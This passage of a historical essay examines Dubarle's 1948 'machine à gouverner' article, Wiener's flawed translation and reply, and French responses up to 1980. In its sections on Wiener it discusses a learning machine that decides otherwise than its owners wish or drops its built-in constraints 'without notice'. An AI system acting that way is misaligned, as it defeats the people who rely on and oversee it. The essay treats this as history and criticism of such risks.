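where *y* is the most likely course of events. An official can put in a cap on the price of bread as *m*, then put in no cap, and compare the two forecasts. In Wiener's English the measured quantities are simply more data and belong in *x*. The formula shrinks to *y* = *f*(*x*, *p*), which gives one forecast and leaves the official nothing to vary.

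A few lines later, Wiener's English still has a state apparatus that covers political decisions, and then a machine that finds "the most favorable decision", but it leaves out how Dubarle got from forecasting to deciding. If a machine can forecast the result of each available step, it needs only a rule for ranking results to recommend a step. Without that stage, only the chess-playing machine remains to support the idea that a forecasting machine could also choose, and Dubarle had presented it merely as conceivable. The omission also affects his main doubt, since a machine that only observes would not spoil its own statistics by acting.

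### Other changes to the argument

Dubarle wrote that a machine for human affairs must use probabilistic thought instead of the deterministic thought "à l'œuvre par exemple dans les actuelles machines à calcul" (at work, for example, in present calculating machines). Wiener's sentence ends with "such as is exhibited for example in modern computing machines", which most readers will attach to the probabilistic thought. They will then conclude that computers already worked in the way a governing machine would need to, and miss a difficulty that Dubarle took seriously.

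Wiener also changes the account of politics as a game. In the French, the processes of government resemble games that combine incomplete rules, a fairly large number of *meneurs* and fairly varied data. Wiener splits the sentence, granting that "these games have an incomplete set of rules" and then adding that "there are other games with a very large number of players". The large number of players now seems to belong to a different kind of game, and an English reader might think that Dubarle had overlooked the main difference between politics and chess.

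Dubarle also uses different words for the people in the game. A *meneur* leads the play, a *joueur* is any player, and the *partenaires* are those who take part, including the mass of the public. Wiener uses "player" for all of them. This matters most in the second condition for a stable forecast, where Dubarle's public relies on one or a few *meneurs de jeu*. In English, players refer their decisions to other players "who have arbitrary privileges", which weakens the idea of leadership. In French, the leaders receive their privileges for the sake of a stable game. Wiener moves the phrase about stability so that it explains why people defer, and gives no reason for the privileges.

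Dubarle calls the state "le meneur le plus avisé", the shrewdest leading player, which Wiener translates as "the best-informed player". Shrewdness includes judgement about how to use information, so the English makes the state's advantage look like a matter of files and data. Nemenyi's comparison of the governing machine with today's intelligence services follows more easily from Wiener's wording than from Dubarle's. Nemenyi was writing in English about Wiener and may have been using Wiener's version.

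Wiener turned most of the conditionals in this passage into plain futures. Dubarle wrote that the machine "définirait" (would define) the state as the shrewdest player, and that the state's privileges, if acquired scientifically, "permettraient" (would allow) it to corner the other players. Wiener wrote "will define" and "will permit", which makes Dubarle sound as though he was announcing the governing machine rather than working out what would follow if somebody could build one. Near the end, Wiener instead weakened a claim about the machine's moral cost. Dubarle wrote that injustice "serait" (would be) the only possible condition of a statistical happiness of the masses, and Wiener wrote that it "may be".

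Dubarle's first condition for a stable forecast is "une suffisante inconscience" (a sufficient lack of awareness) among the mass of players, which Wiener translates as "a sufficient ignorance". A government could remedy ignorance by publishing its figures, but people can have the figures and still not see that someone is using them. Wiener's version also loses the link between "inconscience" and Dubarle's next clause, on paralysing the "conscience" (awareness) of the masses. Wiener also reduces the plural "joueurs avertis" (players in the know) to "a skilled player", whereas in the French a whole informed class could do the exploiting.

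One sentence in Wiener's version is hard to understand. Dubarle wrote of the variation in the rules of the game, "Elle peut être des plus rapides", meaning that it can be extremely rapid. Wiener has "It may even be more rapid than these". "These" can only refer to the situations and reactions in the previous sentence, so the rules would change faster than the things that make them change. A new paragraph starts at "It", which further obscures the connection. Dubarle's point was simpler and more useful to his case, since rules that change very fast leave the machine little time to learn them.

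### Smaller differences

Most of the remaining changes affect emphasis, tone or allusion.

| Dubarle's French | Literal English | Wiener's English |
|---|---|---|
| "les phénomènes économiques ou les évolutions de l'opinion" | economic phenomena or changes of opinion | "the human phenomena of the development of opinion" |
| "un gouvernement unique de la planète" | a single government of the planet | "a human government of this planet" |
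| "des têtes et des appareils coutumiers de la politique" | of the usual heads and apparatus of politics | "of the brain", when it deals with "the customary machinery of politics" |
| "suffit à l'établir" | is enough to establish it | "is considered to establish this" |
| "la coopération suivant le plan" | cooperation according to the plan | "planned co-operation" |
| "meilleur des mondes" | *Brave New World* (its French title) | "the best of worlds" |
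| "toute âme lucide" | every clear-sighted soul | "every clear mind" |
| "un philosophe curieux de ces matières" | a philosopher interested in these matters | a philosopher with "some curiosity as to world matters" |

Later text in the extract makes up for two of these omissions. The first sentence leaves out economic phenomena, but the machine in the next sentence still collects information on production and the market. The single world government is missing near the beginning but appears near the end as "a great World State". However, a reader who sees only "human government" cannot tell why Dubarle thought a single world government was a simpler setting than a world of many states.

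Dubarle's joke was a complaint about politicians and their institutions. Wiener's English directs it at the human brain, which makes it sound more like a theory about the limits of the mind. Wiener also dropped the "qui sait ?" (who knows?) that followed "for good or ill". He wrote that the machine may "supply" the inadequacy, using the word in its old sense of "make up for". Readers who take it in its modern sense will think that the machine provides the inadequacy.

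"The best of worlds" keeps the allusion to Voltaire's Pangloss but loses the one to Huxley's *Brave New World*. Wiener also replaces "soul", a friar's word, with the secular "mind". In the last sentence, Dubarle asked for a philosopher interested in cybernetics and its problems, whereas Wiener's version could describe any philosopher interested in current affairs.

Wiener was careless with words of degree. He strengthened "assez" (fairly) three times, so that a fairly large number of players became "very large", fairly varied data became "extremely complex", and a fairly good example, the Gallup poll, became "very good". He also left out "beaucoup" (a great deal) and "considérablement" (considerably) where Dubarle said how far human affairs complicate the machine's task. These changes make the governing machine seem a little easier to achieve than Dubarle thought.

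Some of the slips look like mishearings, perhaps by a typist taking Wiener's dictation. "Instant" became "instance" in one sentence, though Wiener translated it correctly later. "Unique" and "human" sound somewhat alike in English. Where Dubarle wrote "donc la prévision" (prediction, therefore), the English has "time prediction", which may once have been "then prediction". Mishearing would explain these three slips, but not the changes to the games or to "mesures".

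Wiener's English version has faults, but it can help establish the wording of the French text. In the sentence on injustice, Triclot's quotation lacks the word "possible", while the transcription by Pièces et main d'œuvre includes it. Wiener's "the only possible condition" supports the transcription. He made his translation within a few years of the article, so the word was almost certainly in the newspaper.

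### What later quotations inherit

Anyone who quotes Dubarle from Wiener's book repeats its changes, in which the machine only observes and the state is merely well informed. Those who go back to the French usually avoid these changes, though they may introduce others. The French collective Tiqqun put Dubarle's sentence about the politicians at the head of its essay *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*. The English text has "the insufficiency of the minds and devices of politics". It does not use the word "brain", and it keeps both the conditional and the "who knows?". But the machine would "replace" the insufficiency, which makes poor sense, and the minds and devices are "customary today", whereas Dubarle said that the insufficiency was obvious today. The same wording appears in a copy of the essay posted to the nettime mailing list shortly before MIT Press published a new translation, so it does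 not come from that edition.

Translators have also rendered the machine's name differently. Wiener left "machine à gouverner" in French, which kept it unfamiliar. Futuribles translates the article's title as "Towards the machine of government?", and the English translation of Tiqqun uses "the machine of governance". "Machine of government" is close to "machinery of government", an ordinary phrase for ministries and civil servants, so a reader could easily miss that Dubarle meant a calculating device.

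Wiener's book was translated into several other languages, including Russian and Spanish in 1958 and Italian in 1966, according to Monoskop. Unless those translators looked up the article in *Le Monde*, they had only Wiener's English to work from. Johnson records that Pierre-Yves Mistoulon's French translation, *Cybernétique et société*, appeared in 1952, two years before Wiener's revised edition, and that Ronan Le Roux revised the translation in 2014. Mistoulon could either reprint Dubarle's own words or translate Wiener's English back into French, which would have given French readers Wiener's wording about measuring quantities instead of Dubarle's original. Triclot and Moatti avoid the question by citing the article itself.

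## Wiener's reply: the danger is in who uses the machine

Wiener had considered applying cybernetics to society before Dubarle suggested it, and had decided against trying. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* he agreed with Bateson and Mead that a society is an organisation held together by communication, and that feedback plays a large part in it, but he had doubts about the data.

Besides the steel industry and the Bessemer process, Wiener gave two examples of figures that should not be combined. One was rubber production before and after the rise of the motor car and the growing of rubber trees in Malaya. The other was venereal disease before and after salvarsan, an early syphilis drug, although he allowed that such a table could serve to study the drug itself. He compared a long series of figures to a wide lens, which resolves finer detail than a narrower one only if its glass is uniform.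 A long series that runs through changing conditions is like a lens made of uneven glass.

The exception for salvarsan slightly strengthens the case for Dubarle's machine. A government that capped the price of bread could also compare the figures from before and after, and learn roughly what the cap had done. But this would cover only one cap in one year, and the governing machine has to forecast the effect of the next cap.

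Wiener also thought the human sciences were a poor place to try a new mathematical technique. He compared the problem to that of a creature the size of a molecule using the statistical mechanics of a gas. Statistical mechanics explains the pressure of a gas by averaging over huge numbers of molecules, and an outside observer can ignore what any one of them does. For the tiny creature, the fluctuations hidden by the average are the most interesting events. He also considered the field unsuitable for a newcomer, because estimates about society depend so heavily on an expert's judgement. Dubarle mentioned none of these reservations, so readers of *Le Monde* would not have learned from his review that Wiener had advised against the use Dubarle found so fascinating.

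Wiener had been at least as gloomy as Dubarle about who would hold the new power. His introduction, dated November 1947, ends by discussing the hope that a better understanding of society would outweigh what cybernetics was adding to the concentration of power. He called this "a very slight hope", because he believed that power always collects in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He thought scientists could not suppress the work, since that would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. But they could explain it to the public and keep their own research to fields such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. His reply to Dubarle starts from the same view of power.

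### From chess to war

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener began his discussion of the governing machine with chess. Von Neumann had shown that a chess game played perfectly by both sides always ends the same way, in a win for White, a win for Black or, most probably, a draw. But no machine could work through a whole game of some fifty moves in any reasonable time, because with thirty choices a turn, each further move by both sides multiplies the lines of play by 900. Wiener therefore settled for a machine that looks two moves ahead and scores the resulting positions in a fairly simple way.

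Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, suggested a better way to score positions. His machine would count the pieces and also consider control of the board and how well the pieces protect one another. If the position after two moves was unsettled, for instance because an important piece was about to be captured, the machine would look a move or two further. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that it would play like a strong amateur and possibly like a master. Its game would be stiff and rather dull, but safer than any human player's.

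Wiener admitted that designers liked such machines partly out of vanity. The more serious reason was Shannon's suggestion that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move at each stage. *Theory of Games*, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, had made a deep impression in Washington, and Wiener called the development of such military tactics "a most imminent and dangerous contingency".

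He then quoted Dubarle, whose article was mainly about markets and opinion and mentioned war only in connection with anti-aircraft guns and shells. Both men reasoned from chess to something larger, but Wiener's example of war shows more clearly where people enter the calculation. Somebody has to decide how a chess machine scores each position. Shannon, for example, had to decide what control of the board is worth in pawns. For a war machine, somebody would have to decide how many dead soldiers a bridge is worth, and faster calculation would not make that decision for him. Wiener did not make this point about scoring, but it supports his conclusion.

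### Too crude to rule

Wiener wrote that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, since it had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposeful behaviour. The real danger was that one person or a group of people might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also warned that political leaders might control their populations without the machines, through political techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been designed mechanically.

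He also explained that the machine did not yet dominate people because it could not take into account the vast range of things that they may do. It could do so only in a society "in the last stages of increasing entropy", where the statistical differences between individuals had disappeared. In physics, entropy measures how far a system has run down towards a uniform state. Hot and cold water poured into a sealed flask become lukewarm throughout, and the difference in temperature does not come back by itself. Wiener extended this idea to life in general. In a passage that Heims quotes in his introduction, people swim against a torrent that carries everything towards "equilibrium and sameness", and can at most build temporary enclaves of order. In a society as uniform as the lukewarm water, everyone would respond to a price or a speech in much the same way, so even a crude machine could manage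 them.

Wiener's own theory of prediction does not support this powerful image. His anti-aircraft predictor needed stable statistics, but the pilots could differ. Likewise, if an insurer has 100,000 policyholders who each have a one in a hundred chance of dying next year, independently of one another, it should expect about 1,000 deaths and will seldom be wrong by more than 60 or so. The policyholders need not be alike, and if some run a higher risk and others a lower one, with the same average, the margin of error even shrinks slightly. An epidemic would ruin the forecast, however, because it changes the conditions for everyone at once.

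Wiener's earlier argument about steel and rubber was therefore the better one. It concerned changes over time, which make a statistical forecast fail, whereas the argument from entropy concerns differences between people, which often don't. A government doesn't need identical citizens to forecast how much bread a city will buy. The wish to defend human variety may have led Wiener to the weaker argument. He was also careful to say that the machine's weakness "saves us so far" and that the machine could not "yet" deal with the human situation.

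### The machine already at work

Wiener thought the techniques were spreading even without Dubarle's apparatus. People were already basing new ideas of war, economic conflict and propaganda on the theory of games. He wrote that some government agencies were determined to apply the theory to military and "quasi-military" purposes.

Wiener believed that the Russians were also studying game theory and had perhaps improved on it. Most American work assumed that both sides could calculate without limit and were restricted only by the cards or the position on the board. The Russians, he thought, also took account of the players' psychological limits, especially how easily they tire. A chess player who knows that his opponent fades after four hours may prefer a long, tedious line to the one that is best on paper. Wiener said that the evidence lay more in what the Russians did than in what they said,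 but he gave no example, so this is only his impression. It led him to claim that "a sort of *machine à gouverner*" was now essentially working on both sides of the Cold War. He meant a mechanistic technique that suited "a machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy", rather than a single machine that made policy.

The first edition shows more clearly what made such men machine-like. Heims quotes its attack on organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal that Wiener attributed to many "Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". A government of this kind lacks feedback, like a heating system that keeps sending out heat without a thermometer to measure the room's temperature.

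Wiener made Dubarle's warning apply to the present by extending the name from a device to a method. He also changed what the warning was about. Dubarle feared a machine whose forecasts come true, since only then could the state leave every other player to choose between ruin and cooperation. Wiener's planners could do great harm with wrong forecasts, because a mistake about a tired or frightened opponent might start a war.

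Wiener agreed with Dubarle that scientists needed the help of anthropologists and philosophers. Scientists, he wrote, must know what man's nature and "built-in purposes" are, and "we must know why we wish to control him". In *Cybernetics* he had hoped for little from studies of society, and he did not say that he now expected more. But an anthropologist who found out what wears people down would also be helping the planners Wiener had just described. He seems to have seen this, since he allowed that people would also use the knowledge "as soldiers and as statesmen". His safeguard was to ask why anyone wishes to control people, which is the philosopher's part of the work.

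### Know-what

Wiener then turned to this question of purposes. American newspapers had boasted of "know-how" ever since the atomic bomb, but he thought "know-what" was more important and much scarcer in the United States. By this he meant the ability to determine what our purposes should be as well as how to achieve them. His example was a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the man was fascinated by the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music. Wiener thought this a fine attitude in a schoolboy, and left his readers to judge it in someone on whom the country's future depended.

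Wiener connected the lack of know-what with the absence of a sense of tragedy. The Greeks saw fire as a great benefit but also as a theft from the gods, for which Prometheus was punished with endless torment. Someone who shared this feeling would approach the splitting of the atom with fear. He would not hand over to a machine "the responsibility for his choice of good and evil" and suppose that he no longer had to answer for the choice. Wiener thought modern Americans would accept the machine's skilful decisions without asking much about the principles behind them.

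He described what might happen to them through two stories. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a magic paw for money. Soon a man from the firm where his son works brings him exactly that sum as compensation for the son's death at the factory. (Wiener remembered the sum as a hundred pounds; in the story it is two hundred.) The paw grants the wish literally, and the father had not thought to mention his son's safety. According to Wiener, any decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded" in this way. A machine instructed only to keep bread cheap might recommend a price so low that the bakers stop baking and there is no bread to buy. Wiener advised examining the laws by which such a machine acts before letting it decide anything, and making sure that its principles are ones we can accept.

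The other story comes from the *One Thousand and One Nights*. A fisherman breaks the seal on a bottle and lets out an angry djinnee. Wiener compared the djinnee to a machine that learns and decides by what it has learned, and which "will in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have done, or in a way that we would accept. Wiener doesn't mention it, but the comparison fits the original tale well, because the djinnee had at first meant to make his rescuer rich and changed his mind during centuries in the bottle. The fisherman could not have learned this from an earlier account of the djinnee's intentions. Similarly, the owner of a learning machine may not be able to predict what it will do later by examining its laws beforehand, as Wiener recommends for the literal kind.

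Wiener had given a technical reason for this when he discussed chess. The designer of a learning machine can fix some features of its behaviour, which Wiener called constraints, and leave others as preferences that experience can alter. If the rules of chess are constraints, the machine can learn new tactics but will always play chess. If they are preferences, it "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else. Wiener did not apply this to government, but the same problem would arise there. Dubarle had said that politics is a game with incomplete rules that change as people play, so a designer would not have a full set of rules to build in, and the machine could learn to disregard any he left out.

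Wiener ended by applying both stories to organisations. When an organisation uses people as cogs and levers instead of as responsible human beings, he wrote, it matters little that the parts are made of flesh and blood. Government bureaus, armies, large laboratories and corporations can also carry out an order literally, or pursue something nobody wanted. They will give the right answers only if people ask them the right questions.

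### Is the machine helpless by itself?

A few pages after calling the machines "helpless by themselves", Wiener warned of a machine that need not decide as its owners would. The two statements are compatible if helplessness means only that the machine cannot seize power, since a learning machine governs nobody until someone gives it decisions to make. Wiener made this point when he discussed Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that cannot otherwise act conquer mankind by using people as their organs. He adopted Butler's warning but treated the conquest as a figure of speech. In *Cybernetics* he had been less cautious and called the machine dominance Butler imagined a "non-metaphorical problem", though he was thinking there of factories without workers.

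However, Wiener's summary, that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it", covers two different cases. In one, a group uses the machine to get power over other people, and it does what they want. In the other, people with harmless aims, like the father in the story, get a result that nobody wanted. The summary is true of both cases, but it explains little about the second, where the harm depends on how the machine works and would happen even if its owners meant well. The djinnee therefore weakens the assurance Wiener had just given, but doesn't contradict it.

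His belief that the machines were crude also depended on the date. In the 1954 text he judged that the time was not yet ripe for a chess machine that learned, though it was probably not very far off. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a machine that had learned to play draughts, the work of Arthur Samuel at IBM. Its program gave each position a total

*V* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

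where each *f* measures one feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move, and each *w* is the weight that the program currently gives to that feature. It chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it went back over the results and adjusted the weights, so that the total would come as close as possible to 1 for games that ended in a win and 0 for those that ended in a loss. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. This machine had fixed rules, so it could never have stopped playing draughts, and it was a long way from governing a country. But it did show that a machine could come to make better decisions than its maker, within limits that he had set, and the maker could no longer check each decision by relying on his own skill.

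### What still separates the two men

Dubarle called *Cybernetics* an extraordinary book, and Wiener praised Dubarle's review, quoted it at length and adopted its closing request. These texts hardly read like a quarrel, but Pontoizeau (2016), in *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, describes a lively debate in which Dubarle challenged Wiener with a "virulent" article, and asks whether there is any good reason to side with one of them.

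Even the main correction in Wiener's reply does not really correct Dubarle, who never said that the machine would take power for itself. In the French text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reproduce, the privileges belong to the state and the injustice is deliberate, which it could not be if only a machine were responsible. Wiener did not attribute the idea of a machine taking power to Dubarle, and may have been thinking of readers whom the phrase "governing machine" would alarm. Some of Dubarle's wording does invite the misunderstanding, especially the dream that the machine might make up for the inadequacy of politicians. Triclot comes close to it when he writes that nobody can escape once the mechanism is running, because the giant calculator will always be right.

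Dubarle and Wiener still disagree about what a governing machine would need in order to work. Dubarle thought that the public would have to be unaware or obedient, while Wiener thought that the differences between people would have to disappear. Dubarle's condition is much easier to meet, since many governments have kept their citizens ignorant but none can make them identical. Wiener knew this. In the last chapter of *Cybernetics*, he had argued that small communities keep themselves reasonably steady because people see what their neighbours are doing, and that large societies lose this steadiness, above all when a few people control the press, the radio and other means of communication. That argument would have been a more useful reply to Dubarle than the one about entropy, because it identifies an actual "dispositif de paralysie" and its owners, and suggests that the public could resist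 by keeping its sources of information out of their control.

Dubarle concentrated on a single state with no equal, so he feared permanent subjection. Wiener saw two rival powers, each with its own planners and its own version of the technique. Neither could corner the other as Dubarle's state corners a merchant, and the likelier disaster was a war. Wiener's picture of rival powers fit the 1950s better, though Dubarle had at least mentioned the case of many states before turning to the simpler one.

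They also differed over the kind of wrong involved. Dubarle's rulers know what they are doing. Wiener feared such people too, but his stories are about a person who does not know what he has asked for. He wrote that in the world as the Greeks understood it, punishment also falls on the man "whose sole crime is ignorance". This difference affects how much they could expect from the philosopher both wanted to invite. A philosopher may be able to help engineers who have never thought about what their machine is for, but it is harder to see what he could do about rulers who have thought about it and are satisfied with their answer.

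## French readings from 1950 to the present

The first important French response to Dubarle's article criticized rulers who knew what they were doing and felt no doubt about it. It appeared in September 1950, when the monthly *Esprit*, which the Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier had founded in 1932, published an issue on thinking machines. According to Triclot, no French review had devoted an issue to cybernetics before. Mounier had died that spring, and his successor, the critic Albert Béguin, wrote the editorial. Dubarle contributed an article of some twenty pages. Béguin adopted the political warning from Dubarle's *Le Monde* article, which Dubarle himself was by then giving up.

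### Béguin and the technocrats

Béguin called his editorial "L'âge des robots". He was the literary executor of Georges Bernanos, the Catholic novelist who had attacked machine civilisation in *La France contre les robots*, and Triclot thinks the editorial restates that book's argument with help from Dubarle's article. Béguin feared an inhuman city, like one in Kafka, where the only joy would be "de voir que tout fonctionne bien" (seeing that everything works well). He blamed a "race des technocrates" who placed themselves above political forms and ideas and claimed to lead human societies by no law except measurable efficiency and "la statistique souveraine".

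The argument is better than its language. Suppose a ministry closes every village school that costs more than a fixed sum per pupil. The figures may be right, and the savings may pay for better schools in the towns, but the village also loses its meeting place, which the calculation left out. A minister who closed the school for political reasons would have to defend himself at the next election. The technocrat says he was only following the figures, and since he claims to have no politics, voting out the party in power does not remove him.

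Béguin kept Dubarle's inhuman city and his distrust of happiness measured by statistics, but left out the game, the forecasts and the two conditions for their stability. This made his case harder to dismiss in one way. Dubarle's state can corner its opponents only if its forecasts come true, whereas Béguin's technocrats only have to persuade people to accept the figures as final, so nobody could object that the governing machine did not exist. But he also lost Dubarle's reason for thinking that the happiness of the masses required injustice. In Béguin's version the harm comes from what the ministry failed to count, and a better set of figures might include it. He would presumably have answered that no figure could represent what the village had lost. Triclot places him somewhere between Bernanos's outright denunciation of technocracy and Mounier's less hostile view of the modern world.

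### Dubarle's second thoughts

In a later article, "Idées scientifiques actuelles et domination des faits humains" (current scientific ideas and the mastery of human affairs), Dubarle remarked that a number of books and articles had alerted the educated public by suggesting that science was about to take hold of human affairs in all their complexity and make government rational at last. His own review in *Le Monde* was one of the earliest of these. He now wrote that the resources for scientifically effective government "n'ont presque pas commencé d'exister" (have hardly begun to exist) and that "nous avons devant nous le temps d'y penser" (we have time ahead of us to think about it).

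Triclot, who quotes these sentences with some irritation, finds the same deflating tone in the issue's other two contributors, Guilbaud and the physician Paul Chauchard. On his reading, they too thought there had been too many promises and it was time to get back to serious work. Guilbaud's title, "Divagations cybernétiques" (cybernetic ramblings), fits this description. In Triclot's view, Dubarle left the political reading of the machines to Béguin so that he could concentrate on how far mathematics could describe human affairs.

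In 1950 Dubarle still thought, as he had in 1948, that the governing machine would not arrive in the near future, but his reason had changed. In 1948 the main obstacle was that the rules of the human game change during play. In 1950, at least in the sentences that Triclot quotes, the obstacle is a shortage of means. Dubarle says that these means have hardly begun to exist, so they may exist later, and he would have no need to recommend thinking about the matter in good time if nothing were coming. He sounds calmer than before, but he gives less reason to believe that the machine could never work.

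Dubarle joined the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, which Robert Vallée, a young graduate of the École polytechnique, founded with Wiener and the physicist Louis de Broglie as its patrons. Triclot says that it began in 1950, but the title of a chapter in a history of French cybernetics, *Le Cercle d'études cybernétiques (1949-1953)* (2018), gives 1949. Its members included Couffignal, Guilbaud and two journalists, Albert Ducrocq and Pierre de Latil, who did much to popularize cybernetics. The society's first public effort was a series of lectures under de Broglie in April and May, a few months before Dubarle's article appeared in *Esprit*. De Broglie soon wrote that some of the hopes placed in cybernetics were perhaps exaggerated.

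Guilbaud mattered most for the question Dubarle had raised. In 1956, at the prompting of the historian Lucien Febvre, he founded a centre for social mathematics at the École pratique des hautes études in Paris. The seminar on political and strategic problems that Dubarle attended in the early 1960s met at the same school, and it was one of the few places in France where he could test his claim that politics is a game. His attendance does not prove that he had come to like the idea of a calculated politics. He may have believed there was still time to think about the danger and wanted to do so with the people who understood it best.

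Dubarle also published alongside the planners. According to the archive list in Futuribles' *Revue Prospective*, he contributed to the review's second issue, in January 1959, on the general consequences of the great new techniques. Gaston Berger, whom Moatti describes as the accepted father of French "prospective" (the study of possible futures as a guide to action), wrote for the next issue. Between the 1948 article and the 1959 issue, Dubarle collected five lectures and articles from 1950 to 1952 in *Humanisme scientifique et raison chrétienne*, on cybernetics, nuclear energy and the place of science in human life. He looked to Christian doctrine to resolve the crisis he saw in these areas, whereas in *Le Monde* he had asked only for some anthropologists and a philosopher.

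Dubarle returned to the political argument in an interview with Parinaud from about 1962. He did not mention the governing machine, but he explained why he had given up on a world state. He called world government by a fraternity of scientists a utopia. He thought that even a world with reasonably equal living standards should not have one government, because nations have invented themselves through history and still do. Human beings grow on the earth like vines on a hillside, he said, and Bordeaux is not Burgundy. He wanted nations to work together to raise living standards and spread technical education, but to keep their politics separate.

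Dubarle had also reversed his view of what injustice does to a world society. In 1948 he had held that keeping such a society stable required deliberate injustice. He now thought that "un certain taux d'injustice" (a certain rate of injustice) would lead the world straight to catastrophe, because its peoples lived so close together that they had nowhere left to dump their troubles. He expected the population to double to six billion in fifty years, with more than four billion going hungry, and he feared that inequality would grow together with people's awareness of it. This awareness connects the two positions, because the Leviathan of 1948 depended on a public that either did not notice what was happening to it or was content to leave matters to its leaders. If the world's poor could see their situation, the first of these conditions would no longer hold, and Dubarle thought that they increasingly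 could.

For the same reason, he put some trust in individuals. He borrowed Aristotle's image of a routed army in which one man stops, then the man next to him, until the line holds again. He wanted scientists to learn to refuse, and they were well placed to be the first to stop.

### The Communist objection

Triclot reports, in a single sentence, that the Communist press of the 1950s was extremely critical of cybernetics itself, which it regarded as a mystification from the United States. He names no Communist who replied to Dubarle, so the objection applies to the article only indirectly, though there is a serious version of it.

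In Marxist usage, a mystification makes a relation between people look like a property of things. Exploitation depends on who owns a machine and who works it, so the machine itself does not exploit anybody. On this view, talk of a governing machine would hide the class that governs. The grain merchant's customers are hungry because he owns the grain, and it makes little difference to them whether he sets his price with a pencil or a computer. This is a stronger objection to the phrase "governing machine" than to Dubarle's argument, which ends with people who commit injustice knowingly. But he never said who these people were or how they came to be in charge.

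One passage in Dubarle's article would have been awkward for a Communist critic. It describes a state that coordinates every partial decision and leaves other players to choose between ruin and cooperation "suivant le plan", which looks more like a planned economy than like the United States. Dubarle did not name the Soviet Union, and France had its own, much milder national plan from 1947. Still, Communist critics could avoid discussing the passage by condemning cybernetics for its American origin.

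The hostility did not extend to automatic machinery itself. In 1948 a paper close to the Communist Party had published Bergier's favourable article on Soviet automation. Moatti thinks that Marxist criticism of cybernetics stayed thin in the human sciences because, until the 1980s, Marxists continued to see the machine as freeing the worker. He mentions a 1953 article by André Lentin as one of a few exceptions that historians have hardly studied. Moatti's view is compatible with Triclot's account if the campaign was short and took place mainly in the press. The Russian translation of Wiener's book in 1958 must also have made it harder to dismiss his work as an American hoax.

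### Did the warning help to define the computer?

Triclot, whose essay supplies most of what is known about the *Esprit* articles, argues that descriptions of a new technology, even hostile ones, help to settle what the technology is. Almost nobody in France had seen a computer in 1948, so its purpose was still open, and Dubarle's fantasy supplied one. Without its nightmarish elements, that fantasy is, in Triclot's view, one of the main French definitions of the computer, perhaps the main one: a machine for the rational management of organisations.

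For Triclot, American cybernetics was essentially a physics of signals, while in France it became a science of control and action. French cybernetics was close to operational research, the use of mathematics to plan such things as stocks, routes and schedules, which the new managers and planners favoured. Couffignal's 1963 definition of cybernetics as "l'art de rendre efficace l'action" (the art of making action effective) expresses this outlook and no longer mentions feedback, communication or animals.

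Triclot's most original evidence is Couffignal's calculating machine, whose plan was borrowed from an office. Couffignal said that arranging its parts was above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. For Triclot, the story of the governing machine shows, on the scale of the world, the management logic that this design had already applied on the scale of an office.

He adds that the people concerned all knew one another through the Cercle, Guilbaud's centre and the new societies for computing and operational research. He also sees support in recent histories by Jon Agar and Delphine Gardey, who trace the computer back to office machines and government paperwork rather than to mathematical logic. Neither discusses Dubarle, whose article lies outside the periods or countries they cover, but Triclot calls the article a dazzling confirmation of their view.

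The comparison with Couffignal's machine is weaker than it looks, because a machine can be organised like an office without managing one. Couffignal borrowed the division of labour among clerks only to do sums faster, and a chess machine built on the same plan wouldn't manage anything either. Dubarle's text also shows no sign that he borrowed from Couffignal. He described the calculator's control units as a hierarchy in which some direct others. A reader of Couffignal might have compared them to an office manager and his clerks, but Dubarle compared them to ganglia and the central nervous system, as Wiener's book would suggest.

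Dubarle's list of machines includes the postal cheque centre and the bank, but he makes no further use of either. He bases his case for the governing machine on the predictor and the chess player, which both come from Wiener.

The claim that the article helped to define the computer has less support. Triclot names no engineer, official or company that took the idea from Dubarle. He admits that using a frightening story to think positively about a technology was rather shaky, and that by September 1950 the two had separated, with Béguin keeping the fear and Dubarle the mathematics. The French word "ordinateur" dates from 1955, when Jacques Perret proposed it to IBM, which wanted to distinguish its latest machines from ordinary calculators. IBM already sold machines to offices and did not need Dubarle to tell it that computers could be useful there. The article is good evidence that an educated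 Frenchman could see the computer as an instrument of administration before France had one, but that view probably had older and stronger sources in office machinery and state planning.

### Files, codes and epigraphs

After 1950, writers who made no use of von Neumann or the stability of forecasts took up the warning. Moatti argues that the lack of a developed Marxist critique left room for others, above all the situationists, a small group of revolutionary writers and artists. In 1967 Raoul Vaneigem, in his *Traité de savoir-vivre à l'usage des jeunes générations*, attacked the plan for a "cybernetised" state and "la grande machine kafkaïenne de la cybernétique". He also attacked the "chiens de garde du futur" (guard dogs of the future), experts who praised technical progress in order to prolong the present order, and named Gaston Berger as one of them. Dubarle had appeared in the same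 review as Berger eight years earlier, but Moatti does not suggest that Vaneigem knew Dubarle's article in *Le Monde*.

Dubarle's phrase returned to *Le Monde* on 11 October 1980 in the headline of an article by Lucien Kalfon, "Des machines à gouverner ?". Kalfon was a graduate of the École nationale d'administration, the school that trained senior French civil servants. Pièces et main d'œuvre, who reprinted his article with Dubarle's, mistakenly call him Louis. Kalfon counted 120,000 automated files on people in France, with another 120,000 added every year, and estimated that the average French person appeared in two hundred of them.

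Kalfon worried mainly about administrations connecting their files. A tax office knows one side of a person and a hospital another, so each deals with a kind of abstract man. Combined, the files would produce an ideal portrait that the person might feel pressed to resemble. Computers can also deduce facts that nobody has entered. Kalfon wrote that a machine could use an identity photograph taken today to produce the one that would be taken in twenty-five years, so officials might confront people with facts about themselves that they had never given or even suspected. The law had already had to control the linking of files, and he asked whether it would also have to control deduction.

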